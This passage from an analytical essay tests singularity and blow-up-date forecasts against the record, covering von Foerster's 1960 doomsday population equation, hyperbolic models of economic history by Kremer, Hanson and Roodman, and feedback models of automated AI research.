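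He also expects a lull between one S-curve and the next. In 2012 he wrote that the Internet boom was over for the time being. Outside the United States and the European Union, he expected the share of people online to rise from 18 per cent to a ceiling of 33 per cent in ten years, and he thought a new S-curve would begin only after about a decade of slow growth. The share reached roughly 65 per cent by 2024, without such a lull. His S-curve for US oil had fitted the data extremely closely, and it implied that yearly production would keep falling as cumulative production approached its ceiling. But companies learned to extract oil from shale, and in 2018 US production was higher than in any previous year.

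Modis fitted an S-curve to world population in the twentieth century and got a ceiling of about 9 billion people. When he fitted one to the past two thousand years, the ceiling was 1.75 trillion. He allowed that further S-curves might carry the population towards the higher figure, though slowly and without catastrophe. In that case, the tenfold limit on growth beyond the knee would apply only to the current S-curve.

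These examples don't prove that new S-curves will always arrive in time. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* suggests that limits on how fast people can learn and extract energy might slow the whole series. Kurzweil also accepts a final ceiling, but he estimates from the physics of computation that it is trillions of times above the 2012 level. A trillionfold increase takes 40 doublings, or about 53 years at one every 16 months. Computing could therefore follow an S-curve, as Modis says, and still look exponential until around 2060.

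In a second printed reply, Vinge wrote that the critical question is how much computing power and software superhuman intelligence requires, and whether progress will get that far. If the S-curve levels off above that point, Modis could be right about the shape of the curve and Vinge's singularity would still happen.

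## The population forecast for 13 November 2026

People are much easier to count than milestones, so the 1960 forecast of infinite population is a clearer test of what a blow-up date means. A month before the forecast date, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) put the world population at around 8.3 billion, using United Nations data.

### Why more people should mean faster growth

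Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. They started from the equation dN/dt = aN, where N is the population and a is the birth rate minus the death rate.

Von Foerster and colleagues used game theory to argue that for people the growth rate *a* should rise with population *N*, instead of falling as it does on an S-curve. Animals that cannot communicate well have to compete, and one animal's gain is nearly always another's loss. People can communicate, so they can form coalitions. If these grow large enough, the whole species becomes a single player whose only opponent is nature, and extra members may strengthen it. They pointed to the growth of cities and mass communication as signs that this was happening.

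They therefore set a = a₀N^(1/k), where a₀ and k are constants. This gives

dN/dt = a₀N^(1+1/k), with the solution N = K/(t* - t)^k

where K is another constant. It is the feedback equation with r = 1 + 1/k, so it has a blow-up date for every positive k. Unless the best fit had needed an enormous k, which would have made the growth almost exponential, the population figures could only decide when the date would be.

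### Twenty-four estimates and a birthday

Von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out any that seemed to repeat another source. Their best fit was

N = 179 billion/(2026.87 - t)^0.990

with a typical error of about 7 per cent. They gave the uncertainty as 5.50 years for the date and 0.009 for the exponent. Because the exponent is so close to 1, the population in any year is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left. The doubling time is about half the time left. (The paper prints 0.445 of the time left, but its own equations give 0.50, so the doubling time in 1960 was about 34 years, not 30.)

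The exact day was a joke. 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, according to the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, quoted in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026). Any day from 12 to 16 November rounds to 2026.87, so the birthday was consistent with the fit.

Even the year was less certain than the stated error, because a later date with a higher exponent fits nearly as well. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), the physicist Victor Yakovenko points out that Johansen and Sornette tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 and got exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14, all close to 1, the exponent of a simple hyperbola. In the interactive version of the model on the web page *End of the world in 2026?*, a date near 2100 with an exponent of 1.17 also fits reasonably well.

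Von Foerster and colleagues had their own evidence that the date was stable. They calculated that Charlemagne, with the population figures he could have had, would have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Run backwards, their formula gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, but it puts the first human being 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They accepted that the formula doesn't hold that far back, because their assumption about communication loses its meaning there. But a literal doomsday requires the formula to hold right up to the predicted date.

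### The formula against the record

The table compares the formula with the actual population, in billions, and adds the yearly growth rate that the formula requires.

| Year | Formula | Actual | Growth rate required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.7% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% |
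| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14% |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 | 53% |

For three decades the formula's estimates were slightly too low. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that its accuracy began to falter in about 1993, halfway between the paper's publication and the forecast date. Shendruk also found that it was right only until the 1990s. By 2020 it gave more than three times the actual population.

In the 1960s the population grew by about 2 per cent a year, faster than the formula required, and rose to more than 10 per cent above the forecast. The growth rate then began to fall, and from about 1975 it was lower than the formula's. The gap shrank, but the population stayed above the forecast until the early 1990s.

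This delay helps to explain why the forecast seemed to be doing so well. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?", from *Science* in 1975, and Umpleby's own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", from 1987. The size of the population was about 13 per cent above the curve in 1975 and 8 per cent above it in 1987, and Willms found it still ahead in 1994. But by 1987 the growth rate had been falling for about 20 years, and the forecast could be right only if it kept rising.

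In 1990 Umpleby described the dispute as a scientific revolution in demography. Demographers based their projections on fertility and mortality, while natural scientists also considered people's ability to enlarge their resources by communicating. Communication may well have helped to feed more people, but fertility determined the size of the population.

The actual population is evidence against the forecast even if the date is moved to 2032, the latest year within the stated error of 5.50 years. With the rest of the formula unchanged, a blow-up in 2032 would require about 33 billion people at the end of 2026, four times as many as there are.

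### A projection or a forecast?

Demographers distinguish between a projection, which is a calculation of what would happen if certain assumptions held, and a forecast, which is a claim about what will happen. "If the population grows by 1 per cent a year, it will double in 70 years" is a projection, and it is still true if growth stops next year. Von Foerster and colleagues took up this distinction in a 1962 reply in *Science*, "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies".

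The subtitle of their 1960 paper is a projection, because it gives the date only if the population "grows as it has grown" for the past two thousand years. But parts of the text are forecasts. They wrote that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years" and were confident that technology would keep people fed for at least three more generations. DeGeurin thinks they were right that human ingenuity would keep the world mostly fed.

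Von Foerster and colleagues wanted to reduce the birth rate rather than wait for the hunger or other outside limit that followers of the economist Thomas Malthus expected to stop population growth. They proposed a control called a "peoplo-stat", which would hold the population at a chosen level by keeping births equal to deaths. In 1960 this would have meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. They listed other people's suggestions, such as heavy taxes on larger families and emigration into space, but did not recommend a method.

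The press gave more attention to the date than to the condition attached to it. Science News' *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960) appeared two weeks after the paper.

Using von Foerster's archived papers, MacEachern (2026) found in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that he and his co-authors first planned to have humanity "choke" to death in 2026, then changed this to "squeezed". Von Foerster, who had trained as a magician, defended the paper in *Science* without ever admitting that it was a joke. In 1961 the journal sent him a reader's letter, which he mistook for an attack. He wrote a withering reply, then had to revise it hurriedly when he learned that the letter was also a joke.

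Luis Rocha, a complex-systems researcher who discussed the paper with von Foerster, recalls in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that his aim was tongue-in-cheek. As Rocha remembers it, von Foerster wanted to show that a model with unchanging rules was hopeless, and to persuade people to act before the planet's limits forced change. Rocha was replying to an assessment by Javier Birchenall, which *Science* published as the date approached. Rocha says Birchenall credits the paper with an innovative model and some successful predictions before it ultimately failed, but misses the humour.

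Rocha also thinks von Foerster's larger point was that past data cannot predict a system that regulates itself. The paper only partly supports this reading. Von Foerster and his coauthors thought people could regulate their numbers, but they expected this to be extraordinarily difficult, and their case for trying depended on the old trend continuing if people did not.

### Why growth slowed

Women had about five children on average in the early 1960s and have a little over two today. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) reports that, according to one analysis, global fertility is probably below replacement, the level that keeps a population constant in the long run. Families have therefore come close to the size that von Foerster and colleagues wanted, without worldwide control.

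Cohen criticized von Foerster for not allowing for people choosing to have fewer children. The equation did leave this out, though the paper considered smaller families as a policy. MacEachern found a letter that a woman in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, sent von Foerster in November 1960, arguing that overpopulation would soon cease to be a problem if women could have only the children they wanted. Her view was closer to what happened than the forecast was, and von Foerster replied that he agreed with her wholeheartedly.

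The formula would have failed before 2026 even if nobody had chosen a smaller family. In the early 1960s births added about 3.5 per cent to the population each year. If the birth rate had stayed the same and deaths had stopped, the population would have grown at that rate, but the formula requires faster growth from about 1999. Higher fertility could have postponed the failure only briefly. If every woman had eight surviving children at an average age of 25, the population would quadruple every 25 years, or grow by about 5.5 per cent a year, and the formula requires more than that from 2009.

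The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza built a limit of this kind into the equation. On a simple hyperbola, the number of people added each year is C/(t* - t)². Kapitza changed this to

dN/dt = C/((t* - t)² + τ²)

where τ is a time on the scale of a human generation. The yearly increase now peaks at t* instead of becoming infinite, and the population levels off. According to Yakovenko, Kapitza predicted in 1996 that the increase would peak in about 2007, and later moved the peak to 2000, by which time the increase was already falling. Yakovenko objects that neither year can be the blow-up date of the original hyperbola, because a plot of 1/N from 1800 to 2000 gives a nearly straight line that reaches zero in about 2030.

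On a hyperbola, the growth time (1 divided by the growth rate) equals the number of years left until the population becomes infinite. Yakovenko argues that it cannot fall much below a human life span, just as patterns in a turbulent fluid repeat at smaller and smaller scales only until viscosity dominates. In his fit, the growth time reaches a minimum of 64 years in 1998, or growth of about 1.6 per cent a year.

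The record doesn't support a barrier at that level. World population grew by more than 2 per cent a year at its peak in the 1960s, a growth time of less than 50 years, and Kenya's population grew by nearly 4 per cent a year around 1980. Birth and death rates do limit growth, but world population growth slowed well before reaching that limit.

### Yakovenko's peak in 2030

Yakovenko also disputes that one hyperbola describes the past two thousand years. Using estimates from 10,000 BC to 2023, he found nearly exponential growth until about 3000 BC, when the population took some 2,800 years to grow 2.7-fold. Growth then sped up, and until about 1700 it followed

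dN/dt = N/T + N²/C

where T and C are constants. The first term dominates when the population is small and gives exponential growth. The second dominates when it is large and gives hyperbolic growth. For the years before 1700, the best fit has a blow-up date of 3130. For the years from 1700 to 2000, the same equation with different constants has a blow-up date of 2030.

If these fits are right, extrapolating the growth up to Elizabeth I's time gives a doomsday about 1,100 years too late, so she could not have predicted the date to within 110 years. If that growth had continued unchanged, the population would now be only about 0.8 billion. A change in the growth pattern can bring a blow-up closer as well as prevent one.

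Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. From 1700 to 2000, the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air rose with population, by about 18 parts per million for each extra billion people. But two quantities can rise together without one causing the other, and China, which burned little coal, accounted for a large share of the world's population growth in the eighteenth century.

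To get from the hyperbola to a forecast, Yakovenko put the limit on the population itself:

N = C/√((t* - t)² + τ²)

τ makes almost no difference far from t*. At t*, the population peaks at C/τ, which is 8.23 billion with t* = 2030 and τ = 32 years. This forecast is more useful than Johansen and Sornette's unspecified transition because anyone can check it.

Yakovenko's forecast is doing badly so far. The UN's figure of around 8.3 billion is already above the predicted maximum of 8.23 billion. The World Bank counts that Yakovenko used run slightly lower, but they stood at 8.06 billion in 2023 and would have passed the maximum by about the start of 2026 if they grew by 70 million a year, roughly the UN's rate. The formula also implies growth of only about 0.3 per cent in 2026, while the actual rate is more than 0.8 per cent. In February 2026, Yakovenko still described the peak as imminent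 in *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*.

The second half of the curve is even harder to believe. It mirrors the first half, so the population would fall to 5.8 billion by 2062, an average loss of about 75 million people a year. Births now exceed deaths by about 70 million a year. Yakovenko borrowed the square root from quantum physics, where it describes two energy levels that approach each other without crossing. That is not a demographic reason to expect the population to fall as fast as it rose.

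The UN expects a much later peak. Do the Math's *Watching Population Bomb* (2024) gives the UN's 2022 projection as a peak of 10.43 billion in 2086, and the 2024 revision kept the peak in the mid-2080s. Low fertility does not stop growth at once, because the large generations born earlier are still reaching childbearing age. But the peak could well come sooner than the UN expects. Scientific American's *What Falling Global Birth Rates Really Mean for the Future* quotes the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde as saying that fertility has dropped much faster than anyone had anticipated. Yakovenko allows that the peak might come a decade or two after 2030. He considers that a tiny delay on the scale of human history, but it would be a large error for a forecast made in 2025.

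### Which reading fits the outcome?

The episode gives little support to the idea that a blow-up date marks a real event. The growth rate peaked in the 1960s, more than 60 years before the forecast date. World fertility may have fallen below replacement in 2026, but nobody derived that from the hyperbola, which required fertility to stay above replacement.

The date also did not act as a prediction wall, because a singularity in one equation need not stop people from forecasting with another. In 1958 the UN used assumptions about births and deaths to project a population of about 6.3 billion for 2000, very close to the actual figure. This doesn't refute Vinge, whose wall depends on greater-than-human minds.

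Modis's S-curve fits the recent slowdown better than the earlier growth. In a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate falls from the start, but the world's growth rate rose for centuries before it fell. His ceiling of about 9 billion also looks too low, since the UN expects the population to pass it in the late 2030s.

Sandberg's reading fits best. A hyperbola describes population growth well from about 1700 to the 1960s, after which falling fertility, which the equation left out, slowed growth. But that period was nearly over when von Foerster and colleagues published the equation, so it was not much use as a forecast. By modern estimates, the population grew by about 1.9 per cent a year in the 1950s. Continuing that rate from 1960 gives 4.4 billion for 1980, 5.3 billion for 1990 and 6.4 billion for 2000, all closer to the actual figures than the hyperbola's values.

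## Whether economic history is hyperbolic

Population growth stopped following a hyperbola in the 1960s, but output per person has continued to rise, so total world output could still be following one. If a single accelerating law has governed output for thousands of years, the date when the fitted curve reaches infinity deserves some weight. If growth instead jumped once or twice from one steady rate to another, that date is only an artifact of fitting one curve to separate periods of steady growth.

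### Kremer's model

In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, the economist Michael Kremer (1993) gave a more specific reason than von Foerster and colleagues had for expecting larger populations to grow faster. He started from the fact that inventing something takes the same effort however many people use it. If everyone has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people will produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them.

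In the model, output Y depends on technology A, population p and a fixed amount of land:

Y = Ap^α

α is below 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the last. Output per person is therefore Ap^(α-1). Following Malthus, Kremer assumed that the population grows when output per person is above subsistence and shrinks when it is below. If this happens quickly, output per person stays at subsistence, and the population is proportional to A^(1/(1-α)). With α at two-thirds, a 1 per cent improvement in technology feeds about 3 per cent more people.

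Technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to the number of possible inventors:

(dA/dt)/A = gp

where g is the inventiveness of each person. Putting the two together gives

dp/dt = [g/(1-α)]p²

This is the feedback equation with r = 2. Kremer noted that the population would become infinite at a finite date if birth rates did not eventually fall.

The model can also allow for ideas getting harder to find. Kremer took a more general equation from the economist Charles Jones, dA/dt = gp^ψA^φ, where φ measures how much existing technology helps inventors and ψ measures how much extra inventors add. The feedback exponent for population becomes

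r = 1 + ψ - (1-α)(1-φ)

Suppose existing technology doesn't help inventors (φ = 0), ψ = 1, and α = 2/3. Then r falls only to 5/3, and the population still reaches infinity. Growth can keep accelerating even if ideas get harder to find, as long as each improvement also brings more inventors.

### A million years of population figures

Kremer tested the model on 37 population growth rates from one million BC to 1990. Each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more annual growth. The fitted line passed almost exactly through zero growth at zero population, as the model requires, and explained 92 per cent of the variation in growth rates. If population had kept growing along that line from 1960, it would have become infinite in about 2023.

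The fit is a weak test of ancient growth, however, because ancient growth rates were all so close to zero that even large proportional errors hardly affect it. If the world had followed the same line from 10,000 BC, the 4 million people alive then would have increased to only about 5 million by the year 1, but Kremer's own figure for that year is 170 million. He found some evidence of a different relationship before 200 BC and suggested that people settling new land might explain it.

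His second test compared regions that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the ice age, around 10,000 BC. If the regions started with similar technology and population density, the larger ones would have had more inventors and should have had more advanced technology by about 1500, when European voyages were restoring contact.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
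|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | About 0.001 | 0 |

According to Kremer, the regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, Australia had hunter-gatherers, and Tasmania lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower. The population of Flinders Island, near Tasmania, died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated it. The probability that all five regions would fall in this order by chance is 1 in 120.

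This is better evidence that size helps growth than that growth is proportional to the square of population. To reproduce the Old World's density, Kremer needed an effect of population more than six times as strong as the one in his world figures, and the equation then predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, where the actual figure was 0.36. Larger regions also tend to have more plants and animals worth domesticating, which could produce the same ranking of regions even if the number of inventors made no difference.

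### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson thought that history looked more like a few long periods of steady growth. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) used estimates of world output going back two million years, which the economist Brad DeLong had derived largely from population figures. Hanson replaced the oldest estimates with newer ones and fitted three exponentials to the data.

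| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest part of output |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 2020 |

Hanson combined an old mode x with a new mode y as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). When a = 1, the two are added together, and a higher value makes the switch between them sharper. The best-fitting value of a was 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. His explanation is that farmers and hunters competed for the same land, whereas farming and industry helped each other. Because the change to industry was so gradual, the model doesn't put industry ahead of farming until 2020.

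Hanson's three-mode model had an average error of 1.7 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. But the model has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has two or three, so it should fit better. It has been less successful as a forecast. Using only data up to 1900, it predicted that output would grow 22-fold in the twentieth century, but output grew 37-fold. A simpler sum of four exponentials predicted 35-fold. For 2000 to 2019, Hanson's model implies growth of about 5 per cent a year, which would double output in 13 or 14 years, but the doubling took 19 years.

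Output in this model is finite at every date, but it could still grow extraordinarily fast in the next century. The farming economy grew about 250 times as fast as the hunting economy, and the industrial economy about 140 times as fast as the farming economy. If another transition brought a similar jump, output would double every one to three weeks. In a later abstract, Hanson wrote of a doubling time "measured in days, not years". His estimates of when the transition might happen included 2067, 2075 and 2120, but the same kind of reasoning also gave 1976 and 1996, and no such transition occurred in either year. Two or three earlier transitions are too few to establish a pattern.

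The two kinds of model also imply different amounts of warning. On a hyperbola, growth speeds up for centuries before the blow-up date. In one of Hanson's illustrations, by contrast, a new growth mode raises the growth rate by less than 0.4 per cent of its previous value in 2040 and by 6 per cent in 2041. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

### Roodman's random histories

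David Roodman, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, returned to a single law of accelerating growth but added randomness. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) uses estimates of world output that rise from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. Roodman estimated that the growth rate rises with roughly the 0.55 power of output, so r is about 1.55. Without randomness, the fitted curve reaches infinity in 2047.

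Events such as plagues and wars push economies off any smooth curve. Because growth depends on the size of the economy, these shocks also affect all later growth. An early run of useful inventions enlarges the economy and so brings further inventions sooner, while a plague delays them. Roodman added such shocks to the equation and simulated thousands of alternative histories from 10,000 BC. In a sample of 20, the economy reached infinity before 3000 BC in one history and had still not done so by AD 5000 in others. The median date for reaching infinity was AD 1527.

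Starting the simulations in 2019 moves the median date for reaching infinity to 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either side. The range is much narrower because the economy is already large and close to the explosive part of the curve. Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinity possible but not inevitable, but the chance of never reaching infinity was 1 in 100 million for simulations starting in 10,000 BC and 1 in 10^69 for those starting in 2019.

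These tiny probabilities assume that the equation is correct, and Roodman's own test gives good reason to doubt it. For each date, he fitted the model to the earlier data and checked where the actual value fell among the model's simulations. If the model were right, the actual values would be spread evenly across the percentiles. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, while all four values since 1990 were low. The model therefore underestimated growth in the nineteenth century and has overestimated it recently.

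The gap has widened since 2019. The fitted curve requires growth of more than 8 per cent a year in 2026, but world output has grown by a little over 3 per cent a year since 2022. Hanson's hyperbola reaches infinity 43 years earlier than Roodman's, so the choice of data and method can move the date by much more than the stated 16 years.

### How good are the ancient figures?

Kremer, Hanson and Roodman all relied heavily on the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. As Roodman notes, McEvedy and Jones admitted how hypothetical their early estimates were, though they insisted they hadn't "just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Book and Sword's *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* (2015) points out that serious population estimates differ by a factor of three for the Roman Empire under Augustus and by a factor of 20 for the Americas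 in 1492. It also objects that McEvedy and Jones tended to choose figures that fitted exponential growth, so using those figures as evidence of exponential growth would be circular. Kremer had argued that any such bias would work against his model.

Errors of this size can erase the acceleration before 1500. With McEvedy and Jones's figures, the population grew by 0.037 per cent a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1, and by 0.061 per cent a year from then to 1500. But Kremer's appendix also lists estimates by the demographer John Durand, whose midpoint for the year 1 is 300 million instead of 170 million. With Durand's figures from the year 1 on and the same starting point in 10,000 BC, growth slowed slightly, from 0.043 per cent a year before the year 1 to 0.035 per cent afterwards.

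Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) is the most thorough criticism of the hyperbolic view. He traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to what seemed to be a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. He also examined newer archaeological data and concluded that the better-founded datasets conflicted at least weakly with a growth rate proportional to the size of the economy. Growth did speed up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel found that a one-off transition explained this at least as well as a trend going back to the first farmers.

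Roodman's chart shows how easily such a transition can be mistaken for a hyperbola. Its horizontal axis shows the number of years before 2047 on a logarithmic scale. The period from 1700 to 2019 takes up about 40 per cent of its width, so even a fairly sudden industrial take-off looks like part of a long, steady climb.

In a reply to Garfinkel, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 were probably too poor to use. He thought removing them should make people less certain about both models, but should not favour separate growth modes. A model with separate modes needs more parameters, and three exponentials fit the better data after 1500 very badly. Roodman also objected that Garfinkel had focused on rejecting r = 2, even though any r above 1 gives a blow-up date. Garfinkel's own fit to population before 1700 gave r between about 0.8 and 1.5, a range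 that includes both exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity at a finite date.

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* used another test for jumps. On a hyperbola with r = 2, an economy that doubles in 50 years should already have doubled in the 100 years before that, but a sudden jump could skip the slower doubling. The only times that output doubled in some number of years without first doubling in four times as many were before 3000 BC, where the data are poorest. The Industrial Revolution counts as gradual on this test, but industry spread from country to country, which would smooth the world total even if each country changed abruptly.

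More recent work by Yakovenko supports a break in the population trend. His fits for the years before and after 1700 cross in 1693, and population grows about four times as fast on the later curve as on the earlier one at the same population size. That is hard to reconcile with one unchanging law, but growth after the break was still hyperbolic for about three centuries. The evidence for acceleration is therefore much stronger for that period than for the ten thousand years before it.

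A history of separate growth modes would not rule out another acceleration. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* says that if the modern economy began with a fundamentally new mode, it is natural to ask whether an even faster one could follow. Garfinkel still thought there was less reason to expect explosive growth than people had supposed, because a one-off change gives no trend to extend.

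### Why the acceleration stopped

Kremer's own explanation is that rising output stopped leading to more people. For most of history, better technology meant more food and more surviving children, some of whom became inventors. But a population can only grow so fast, and once technology improved faster than that, income per person rose. At higher incomes, people began to have fewer children, because education cost more and parents lost more pay for time spent away from work. So rising incomes, rather than food shortages, slowed population growth.

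The blogger Scott Alexander plotted how long the world economy took to double. The doubling time seemed to be heading for zero in the early twenty-first century until it levelled off around 1960, and he concluded that the singularity had been cancelled. In his account, industrial societies turned their extra output into machines instead of people. A tractor can replace farm workers but can't invent anything, so a richer world no longer automatically had many more inventors.

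This explanation needs a further assumption. World population has nearly tripled since 1960. In Kremer's simplest model, that should have nearly tripled the rate of technological progress. But *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, finds that output per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up.

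Jones's version of the equation deals with this by making φ less than 1. In the long run, technology then grows at a rate of ψn/(1-φ), where n is the population's growth rate. Kremer estimated φ at about 2/5 and ψ at about 6/5, which would make technology grow twice as fast as the population. A larger but more slowly growing population would therefore bring slower progress, and if the population stopped growing, progress would eventually fade towards zero. On these assumptions, the next century would bring a slowdown instead of an explosion, unless something other than population growth kept adding researchers.

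The 1960 date also fits the world as a whole better than it fits the richest countries. Alexander himself thought that Britain had stopped growing hyperbolically by about 1900. World growth could keep accelerating after that because populations elsewhere were growing faster and poorer countries were adopting existing technology.

### Could machines restore the link?

Alexander conjectured that AI could turn money into researchers again. If machines could do research, a richer society could build more of them without waiting for children to grow up, and the machines' discoveries would make it richer still. Sandberg had similarly suggested that growth could become extremely rapid if "mental capital becomes copyable".

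Roodman gives an example of this kind of feedback. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. It invests enough to double all four in a generation. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The next generation's investment is four times as large, which takes each input from 2 to 6 and output to 36. In the generation after that, output grows 49-fold. In Solow's standard model this can't happen, because labour and technology grow at fixed rates that don't depend on output.

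The example never reaches infinity, because each round takes a generation. Roodman thinks that real delays in adopting inventions would likewise keep output finite, though still possibly enormous. Growth could also destroy what it depends on. When his model included natural resources that the economy uses up, the simulated economy boomed and then collapsed. He therefore takes the predicted infinity as a sign that the economy is unstable. He considers AI the most plausible cause of another explosion.

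Davidson's report, published on the website of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), finds that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth once machines can substitute very effectively for human labour. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* replies that such predictions depend on a knife-edge assumption about the returns to extra machines and equipment, much like the one Solow criticised.

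The historical record can't settle this disagreement, even if the ancient figures are right. Kremer's exponent depends partly on α, which describes how many more people a fixed amount of land can feed as technology improves. Machine researchers would need chips and electricity instead of farmland, so their feedback exponent could be higher or lower than the one for people.

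## What would have to be true for AI progress to blow up

If AI systems did the work of improving AI, every improvement would enlarge the research workforce. Whether progress then blew up would depend largely on how much harder each new improvement was to find.

### The feedback exponent for AI research

Most current models start from the equation by Charles Jones that Kremer used for population. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, write it as

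dA/dt = E^λA^(1-β)

where A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. λ is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work or cannot divide it up well. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With any β above zero, a research staff of fixed size produces slower and slower percentage growth.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and that A measures how efficiently AI systems run. Doubling A lets the same computers run twice as many of them, so E = kA. Substituting this gives

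dA/dt = k^λA^(1+λ-β)

The feedback exponent r is therefore 1 + λ - β. If λ is greater than β, r is above 1 and A reaches infinity at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* derives the same exponent but points out that this version describes an explosion of efficiency, since no AI system in it becomes more intelligent.

The AI research workforce could be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In one test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers, a figure that could be about ten times too high or too low. This assumes that expert-level systems will need no more computing power to run than today's systems. But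 the number of researchers enters the equation through k, so it affects how fast progress starts but not r.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives a simple example. One AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so that the same hardware can run two systems. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after takes 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress accelerates only if the number of papers needed for each doubling grows more slowly than the number of systems writing them.

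### What the estimates imply

Researchers usually report the ratio λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. The ratio is above 1 exactly when r is, but the two can be quite different. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, the ratio is 2 and r is 1.3.

Eth and Davidson cite estimates of the ratio by the research group Epoch AI. The central estimate for computer vision was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. The estimates for less closely related problems were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for solving logical formulas. Chan and colleagues rely on later work by Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. Two of the three 90 per cent intervals include values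 below 1, so progress might fade even on these figures.

Chan and colleagues average the three areas and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r equal to 1.39. Each doubling then takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so what would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks. The infinitely many remaining doublings would take less than two more months in total. The blow-up date in this calculation is therefore a good guide to when progress becomes extremely fast, provided that the exponent is right and stays constant.

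A λ of 1.40 is suspicious, though. Economists normally require λ to be at most 1, because duplicated work can only reduce the benefit of extra researchers. With a λ of 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. If λ is 1 and the ratio stays the same, β is 0.72 and r is 1.28. Progress still accelerates, but it takes about 23 months to become ten times as fast.

Chan and colleagues list several other reasons for doubt. The data come from years when computing power was also growing fast, so the estimates may be too high because they credit software with some progress that depended on hardware. Most of the estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which would make them too low. They measure how efficiently developers can train a model, but the size of the workforce depends on how efficiently the model runs. And researchers have tested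 equations of this kind only on growth of a few per cent a year.

Even a correct estimate of λ might not hold as the workforce grows. Standard models assume that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this is implausible because researchers eventually run out of separate tasks that they can work on at the same time. The article still predicts that automated research will produce a technological explosion.

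Experiments need computers too. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data available suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody yet knows whether experiments have to grow that much. Small experiments may reveal little about large models, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments.

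### More researchers and better researchers

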